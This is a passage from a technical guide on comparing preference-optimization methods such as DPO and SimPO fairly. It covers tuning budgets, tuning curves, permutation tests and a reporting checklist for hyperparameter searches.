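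Configurations usually do differ, so part of a winner's lead is real. If the true differences have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and chance adds one of $s$, the expected share of the lead that survives a new run is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

If true differences between settings and noise between runs both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 27 settings will appear to score about 2.8 points above the mean. The expected advantage in a new run of that setting is half as large.

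Hoque and Hossain's best model, with an error rate of 3.5%, was the best of 16 training runs (four training-set sizes with four seeds each). Three other runs with the same training set averaged 4.07%, slightly worse than the 3.97% from the smallest training set.

Retraining the winning configuration with new seeds removes the effect of a lucky training run, but the configuration may also happen to suit the prompts used in the search. Scoring the original checkpoint on new prompts is not enough either, because a lucky checkpoint can be better on every prompt even if its configuration is no better. Researchers should therefore fix the chosen configuration for each method, including DPO, train each several times with new seeds, and score the models on prompts that were not used in the search. They should leave the search scores out of the final average.

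### Comparing groups of methods

A permutation test can compare kinds of method rather than individual methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues used one to compare pairwise and pointwise losses. If the kind of loss made no difference, all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods' best scores into two groups of four would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the first group's advantage is at least as large as in the real division.

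| Benchmark | Pairwise lead, Llama 3B | p | Pairwise lead, Llama 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The 8B results all have the smallest p-value this test can give, because the two groups separated completely on every benchmark. The test can detect this pattern even if no two individual methods differ reliably, because random variation in single training runs would rarely produce it.

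The p-value does not measure the size of the gap, since any complete separation gives 0.014. It also does not show that any pairwise method beats DPO, which is in the pairwise group. The four benchmarks score the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations. The test also cannot show that the ranking type caused the gap, because the losses differ in other ways.

The groups must also be chosen before seeing the scores. Putting the four highest of any eight different scores in one group gives a p-value of 1/70, so that p-value is not evidence of a difference if the scores determined the grouping. The test is one-sided, and without a prediction about which group would score higher, the smallest possible p-value doubles to 0.029. Adding one method to each group would lower the smallest possible one-sided p-value to 1/252, or 0.004.

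## Setting a tuning budget and reporting it

Researchers have to divide a limited tuning budget between the new method and the baseline, and the split can determine which method scores higher. A confidence interval can show that one trained model beats another, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the researchers searched for each model's hyperparameters.

### Five rules for a fair comparison

| Rule | Question it answers | Methods it favours |
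|---|---|---|
| Same settings for all | What happens if I change only the loss in an existing recipe? | Those that happen to suit the shared settings |
| Published defaults | What will I get if I copy each method's recommended settings? | Those whose defaults come from a similar model and dataset |
| Same number of trials | Which method is best if I can train $n$ times? | Those with few hyperparameters or well-chosen search ranges |
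| Same compute | Which method is best for a given GPU bill? | Those with cheap training runs |
| Best result of each | How good can each method get? | Flexible methods, and whichever got the longest search |

Shared settings save compute because they need no search. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models forget during post-training, uses one set of hyperparameters across models. However, it gives SFT and DPO different learning rates, chosen so that the trained models do about equally well in the training domain. Matching performance in this way is sensible when comparing side effects, because a method that barely changes a model will also make it forget little.

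Giving each method the same number of trials puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. If each hyperparameter has three candidate values, DPO has 9 configurations of learning rate and beta, while SimPO has 27 because it also has gamma. Nine trials would cover all of DPO's grid but only a third of SimPO's. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the ratio of gamma to beta, but then they are testing a simpler version of SimPO. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) similarly argues that Adam with only its learning rate tuned and Adam with all four settings tuned are effectively different optimizers, since the first is easier to tune but the second can perform better.

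The search ranges matter as much as the number of trials. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) treats the range as part of the method, which rewards methods whose good settings are easy to specify in advance. But people who invent a method usually know the right range for it better than for the baseline. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) doubts that anyone can fully correct for such experience. With DPO, relying on earlier advice may even hurt, since the often-recommended betas of 0.1 to 0.5 are far above the best values found on Llama 8B.

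Giving each method the same number of trials can also mean giving them very different amounts of compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's DPO runs took 20 minutes and SimPO runs took 14, while runs of SGRPO, a version of GRPO, took 84 minutes on two GPUs. The compute for 12 DPO runs is enough for 17 SimPO runs but only one SGRPO run.

Comparing only the best results hides how hard they were to find, so Ahrabian and colleagues also compared methods at their 75th-percentile configurations. DPO won 47.5% of comparisons with SimPO when both used their best configurations, and 44.3% at the 75th percentile. The 75th-percentile result depends on the search grid, however, because adding poor configurations lowers it.

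Results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers and other training algorithms, show how much the rule can matter. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on nine tasks, including image classification and translation. Higher scores mean faster training, and a configuration fails if its average score is 0.20 or less.

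| Algorithm | Hyperparameters | Failed configurations | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because its configurations almost never fail. NAdamW is best for using one configuration on every task, and Muon is best for tuning each task separately. The number of hyperparameters explains only part of these differences, since DiLoCo has one more than NAdamW.

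### Expected best score after n trials

Researchers can avoid committing to one budget by plotting a tuning curve, which shows the best score to expect after $n$ trials. Dodge and colleagues calculate it from the scores of a search that has already finished, so it needs no extra training. With $B$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$, the expected best of $n$ random draws is

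$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The term $(i/B)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ draws come from the $i$ lowest scores. Subtracting the corresponding probability for $i-1$ leaves the probability that $v_i$ is the best score drawn.

Suppose method A scores 50, 52, 54 and 58 over four configurations, and method B scores 53, 54, 54 and 55. For two trials, the weights from lowest to highest score are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so A's expected best score is

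$$\frac{50 + 3\times52 + 5\times54 + 7\times58}{16} = 55.1$$

The same calculation gives 54.4 for B. With one trial, the expected score is the mean, which is 53.5 for A and 54.0 for B. B is therefore the better choice for someone who can train only once, and A is better for someone who can train twice.

This formula can draw the same configuration twice, which a real search would avoid. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it underestimates the expected best score on average, and proposed drawing without replacement:

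$$U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_i$$

For two trials, this averages the better score in each of the six possible pairs.

| Trials | A, with replacement | B, with replacement | A, without replacement | B, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.0 | 55.0 |

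Drawing without replacement is the better default because the bias from drawing with replacement can reverse a ranking, although it does not do so here. In a simulation with 25 scores per method, Tang and colleagues found that drawing with replacement favoured the wrong text classifier, on average, at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

Either curve is uncertain when it comes from a short search. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 configurations from the same search results and got contradictory answers about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. A standard inequality shows why. With 95% confidence, the estimated share of configurations that score below any given value is accurate only to within

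$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2B}}$$

This is 27 percentage points for 25 configurations, 39 for 12 and 68 for four. The four scores in the example therefore illustrate the formula but are too few to choose a method. Lourie and colleagues derive tighter confidence bands and provide them in a free library, opda. They call the evidence strong if the two methods' bands are separate across a substantial part of the curve. Their own example used 48 configurations per model.

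The curve also assumes that the configurations are a random sample from the search range. If researchers tried some settings by hand and then moved towards the better ones, the curve describes only their search, and another user may need more trials. For a completed grid, the formula without replacement gives the expected best score from trying $n$ cells at random.

A tuning curve can also reveal an untuned baseline in a published paper. The paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset of science questions, reported that its new model, DGEM, beat three older ones. Dodge and colleagues tuned all four models by random search. On average, the simplest baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published score, while DGEM needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model scored well above its published result, and which model scored best depended on the budget.

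### Protocols that researchers have used

Spangher and colleagues gave each of their 17 algorithms a grid of 27 configurations, with three values for each of three hyperparameters. They chose the ranges after talking to the methods' inventors, which reduces the risk of trying the wrong values for a baseline.

The published record doesn't fully match this plan. For two algorithms, it lists only two values of the third hyperparameter, which leaves 18 configurations each, and for another algorithm it lists none. Nine of the best settings use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is not in the stated grid. Even 27 configurations for every algorithm on all three tasks would come to about 1,400 runs, but the paper reports more than 3,500. So readers can't tell how many trials each algorithm had. The best DPO setting for summarization also has a beta of 0. That would make the usual DPO loss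 constant, so beta must mean something else here.

Li used the same code for every algorithm but did not control the hyperparameter search. The codebase covers 51 algorithms, and adding another requires writing only its loss function. But the algorithms share any bugs in that code, as the seed error showed.

The AlgoPerf competition treats hyperparameter search as part of each entry. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants submit one search range for all tasks. The organizers sample five configurations from it and keep the fastest, then repeat this five times with different seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, entrants get no separate trials, and any time their algorithm spends tuning itself counts as training time.

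Taking the median of five searches changed the results on one image-classification task. The baseline and two other entries reached the target in at least one search, but not in the three out of five that the rules required. If each entry had been given only one search, a lucky one would have counted as a success.

The 2026 AlgoPerf results also show why papers should report their settings. Second place went to AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, a standard optimizer. The entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that actually used the slow average came 12th of 13.

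*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a protocol that would also suit DPO. Every optimizer gets 50 or 100 trials, depending on the dataset, and each trial runs for at most 20% of the full training length. The best configuration then runs for the full length with three seeds. The reported score comes from the end of training, because picking the best checkpoint would be another search on the test data.

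### What papers leave out

Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting experiments, based on one that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required with every 2019 submission. They then checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference.

| Item | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Scores on validation data | 24% |
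| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Most papers reported the settings they selected, but few gave enough information to judge how they had searched for them. These figures are old, and the field may report more now. More recently, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examined the baselines in 20 scientific machine learning papers and found that seven came from a hyperparameter search, three from other tuning on validation data, and ten from fixed settings.

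A paper can describe its search well and still report only the best of several runs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which trains models with DPO on responses from weaker models, tries the same number of hyperparameter settings for every dataset. For its best set-up, it then searches over four dataset sizes and takes the best of five seeds, following Tulu 3. Picking the best seed is reasonable for a model that people will use, but the best of five scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's mean score, if scores are normally distributed. The paper discloses this step, so readers can allow for it.

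### The cost of tuning every method

One objection is that few research groups have the compute for this much tuning. The total hours reported vary greatly, although hours on different hardware are not directly comparable.

| Study | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 7B | About 235 GPU-hours |
| *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* | Diffusion models | About 1,400 GPU-hours |
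| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama, up to 14B | 11,849 GPU-hours |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Over 30,000 TPU-hours |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium | About 86,000 GPU-hours |

At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments would cost about $258,000. They were mapping how three methods behave across wide hyperparameter ranges, so a paper with one new method and one baseline needs far less. They tested 24 combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO, five betas for DPO and six for length-normalized DPO, each with several learning rates and two training lengths.

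Li's DPO runs at 7B took about 6 GPU-hours each with LoRA, so 12 full runs would take 72 GPU-hours. Stopping all but the best four after 30% of training cuts this to 38 GPU-hours. Five final runs with new seeds add 30, for a total of 68 GPU-hours, or about $205 per method before evaluation. Li's runs used little data, so a full pass over UltraFeedback could cost much more, but stopping runs early would still save the same fraction of the tuning cost.

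Published tables of runs can further reduce the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores and training compute of their DPO runs at several points in training, with code for simulating different search methods. Researchers can use the table to decide how many trials to run and when to stop the weak ones. It is less useful as a source of baseline scores, because each configuration was run with only one seed and the release doesn't include the trained models. For a fair comparison with these scores, a new method would have to start from an equivalent SFT checkpoint and use the same data and evaluation.

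A group with a small budget can also give the baseline more trials than its own method. As Dodge and colleagues point out, if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner would not change the conclusion. For example, running four trials for a new method and 12 for DPO uses less compute than running 12 for each, and a win for the new method would be hard to attribute to tuning. If DPO wins, the result is inconclusive. The argument also fails if all 12 DPO trials miss its good settings.

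### A one-page reporting list

The entries in the right-hand column are invented. A paper should give the same information for every method it compares.

| Item | What to report | Example for a DPO baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | How the paper divides the budget between methods | Same number of trials |
| Starting point | Checkpoint, reference model, and which weights train | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, also the reference; LoRA, rank 16 |
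| Data and format | Dataset revision, pairing rule, number of pairs, template and tokenizer versions | 52,418 pairs; file and template hashes in the appendix |
| Loss | Formula with the final values filled in, and code version | $-\log\sigma(0.01\rho_w - 0.01\rho_l)$, summed over tokens |
| Search range | Every value tried, and where the range came from | Learning rates $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$; betas 0.003 to 0.1; ranges from earlier papers |
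| Trials | Number started, stopped early, finished and failed, including manual ones | 12 started, 8 stopped at 30%, 4 finished, none failed |
| Selection | The score and prompts that decided the winner | Mean of two chat benchmarks on 400 development prompts |
| Search results | A score for every configuration, and whether the best is at an edge | Full table in the appendix; best not at an edge |
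| Final runs | New seeds, mean and standard deviation on unused prompts | 5 seeds, 24.1%, standard deviation 0.9 |
| Evaluation | Benchmark version, decoding settings, and judge or matching rule | Temperature 0.7; one judge for all methods |
| Difference | Gap to the new method, its interval, and what the interval covers | New method 1.2 points higher; −0.1 to 2.5 across seeds |
| Cost | GPU-hours for search, final runs and evaluation | 38, 30 and 12 |

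With the full table of search results, readers can draw the tuning curve themselves and look up the budget they can afford.

### Applying the list to a paper

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) proposes a preference loss called MMPO and compares it with DPO and SimPO on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. It searches settings for all three methods at each model size, so the DPO and SimPO baselines are tuned too. The search starts with the same six learning rates for each method, from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$.

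The learning-rate range and the other starting values are less favourable to the older methods. The lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$, is the highest that the original SimPO search tried. If the best 8B run for DPO or SimPO uses that rate, a reader should ask for runs at lower rates. The learning-rate search also holds beta at 0.1 for all three methods, which is common for DPO but at least ten times too small for SimPO. At that value, SimPO's loss is nearly the same for solved and unsolved pairs, as in Li's runs. Tuning the other settings afterwards, at the learning rate this search selects, may miss the best combination.

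The paper selects configurations by accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This treats the three methods alike, but it may not select the models that give the best answers. Mahadik and colleagues found that a related measure, accuracy on the training pairs, predicted benchmark rankings poorly for models with 4B or more parameters.

A reader can therefore give more weight to a lead over DPO than to a lead over SimPO, especially at the smaller sizes, where higher learning rates are more plausible. The most useful extra experiment would be a joint search over SimPO's beta (2 to 10) and learning rate (below $10^{-6}$) at 8B. If MMPO still leads after that search and several new seeds, poor tuning of SimPO is unlikely to explain the lead.
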